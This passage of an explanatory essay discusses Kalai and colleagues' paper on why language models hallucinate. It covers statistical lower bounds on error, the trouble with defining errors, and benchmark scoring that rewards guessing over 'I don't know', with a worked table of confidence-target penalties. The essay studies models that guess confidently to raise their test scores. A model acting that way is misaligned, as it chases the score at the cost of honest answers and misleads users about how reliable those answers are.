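Birthdays have no pattern, so if the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If it always names a date, it will be wrong about such people nearly every time. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often questions will concern such people using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If ten birthday notices include four for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each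 for three other people, three of the ten are single occurrences, so we should expect about 30% of further questions to be about people who have not appeared.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts several terms, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With 364 wrong dates and no calibration error (δ = 0), the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. The 20% minimum therefore holds only approximately, and only for very large training sets.

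Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. A model that considers only the previous two words can't tell whether to end "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time across that sentence and its counterpart with "He". Mistakes in the training text cause further errors. Kalai and colleagues also list questions that differ from the training text as a cause, but they give no formula for how much error those add.

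### What the theory leaves open

Several researchers have argued that language models will always produce some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never produce a falsehood. That program would resemble METEO and share its limitation. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

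Defining "error" is another difficulty. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version of the theory did not include questions or the option to answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), which builds on that version, notes that it has no notion of truth apart from the training text. Under the 2024 version, a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theory avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements count as errors, but it still treats all errors as equally bad, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

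The paper accepts these limits on degree and adds that some errors depend on what the user meant. If someone asks about "phones" and means land lines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate but useless.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

The second part of the explanation is post-training, in which developers adjust the base model to be more useful and truthful. This stage could teach the model to decline. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before post-training and less well afterward. The base model's confidence therefore held some of the information a user would need to judge its answers.

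Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, as was also true in ATIS from December 1993 on. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

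*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, as in *Jeopardy!* and, on a different scale, the ATIS tests before 1993. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula), and 90% means 9.

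Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and on the other 40 a guess has a 25% chance of being right. The first model declines those 40 and the second guesses.

| Scoring | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 60 | 70 |
| Target 20% (penalty 0.25) | 60 | 62.5 |
| Target 50% (penalty 1) | 60 | 40 |
| Target 75% (penalty 3) | 60 | −20 |

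A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the model with 30 wrong answers over the one with none. In the second row, guessing is worthwhile because 25% is above the target, so the rule does not always favor declining.

Kalai and colleagues want such confidence targets in the established tests, not only in special hallucination tests, which developers can ignore while pursuing higher scores elsewhere. Stating the target in the instructions also matters. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that often declines and one that rarely does may each score best under some penalty, so the test can't show which is better. With a stated target, the best model is the one that adjusts how often it declines to suit the target. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and testers can check it by comparing how often a model answers, and how often it is right,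 at several targets.

The argument shows what a model built to maximise its score would do. It is weaker evidence that the tests cause the guessing, because developers also train models on their own rewards, which need not match any public test. Kalai and colleagues do not test the causal claim by training one model under two scoring rules. The best support for it is still the ATIS record, where most groups stopped declining questions once doing so no longer helped their scores, although the programs and questions changed at the same time.

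Giving a model access to a search engine reduces false answers but leaves the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with calculation errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so it didn't need to decline.

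A fairer score would not fix a bad estimate of confidence either. With a target of 50%, Kamath's network should give any answer in which it has 60% confidence. On familiar questions, such answers were right 80% of the time and would earn an average of 0.6 points each. On unfamiliar questions, they were right 45% of the time and would lose an average of 0.1 points each, so the network would do better to decline, even though answering would follow its instructions correctly. Current models are far more capable, and their confidence may be more reliable on unfamiliar questions, but a test that used only familiar topics would not show whether it was.
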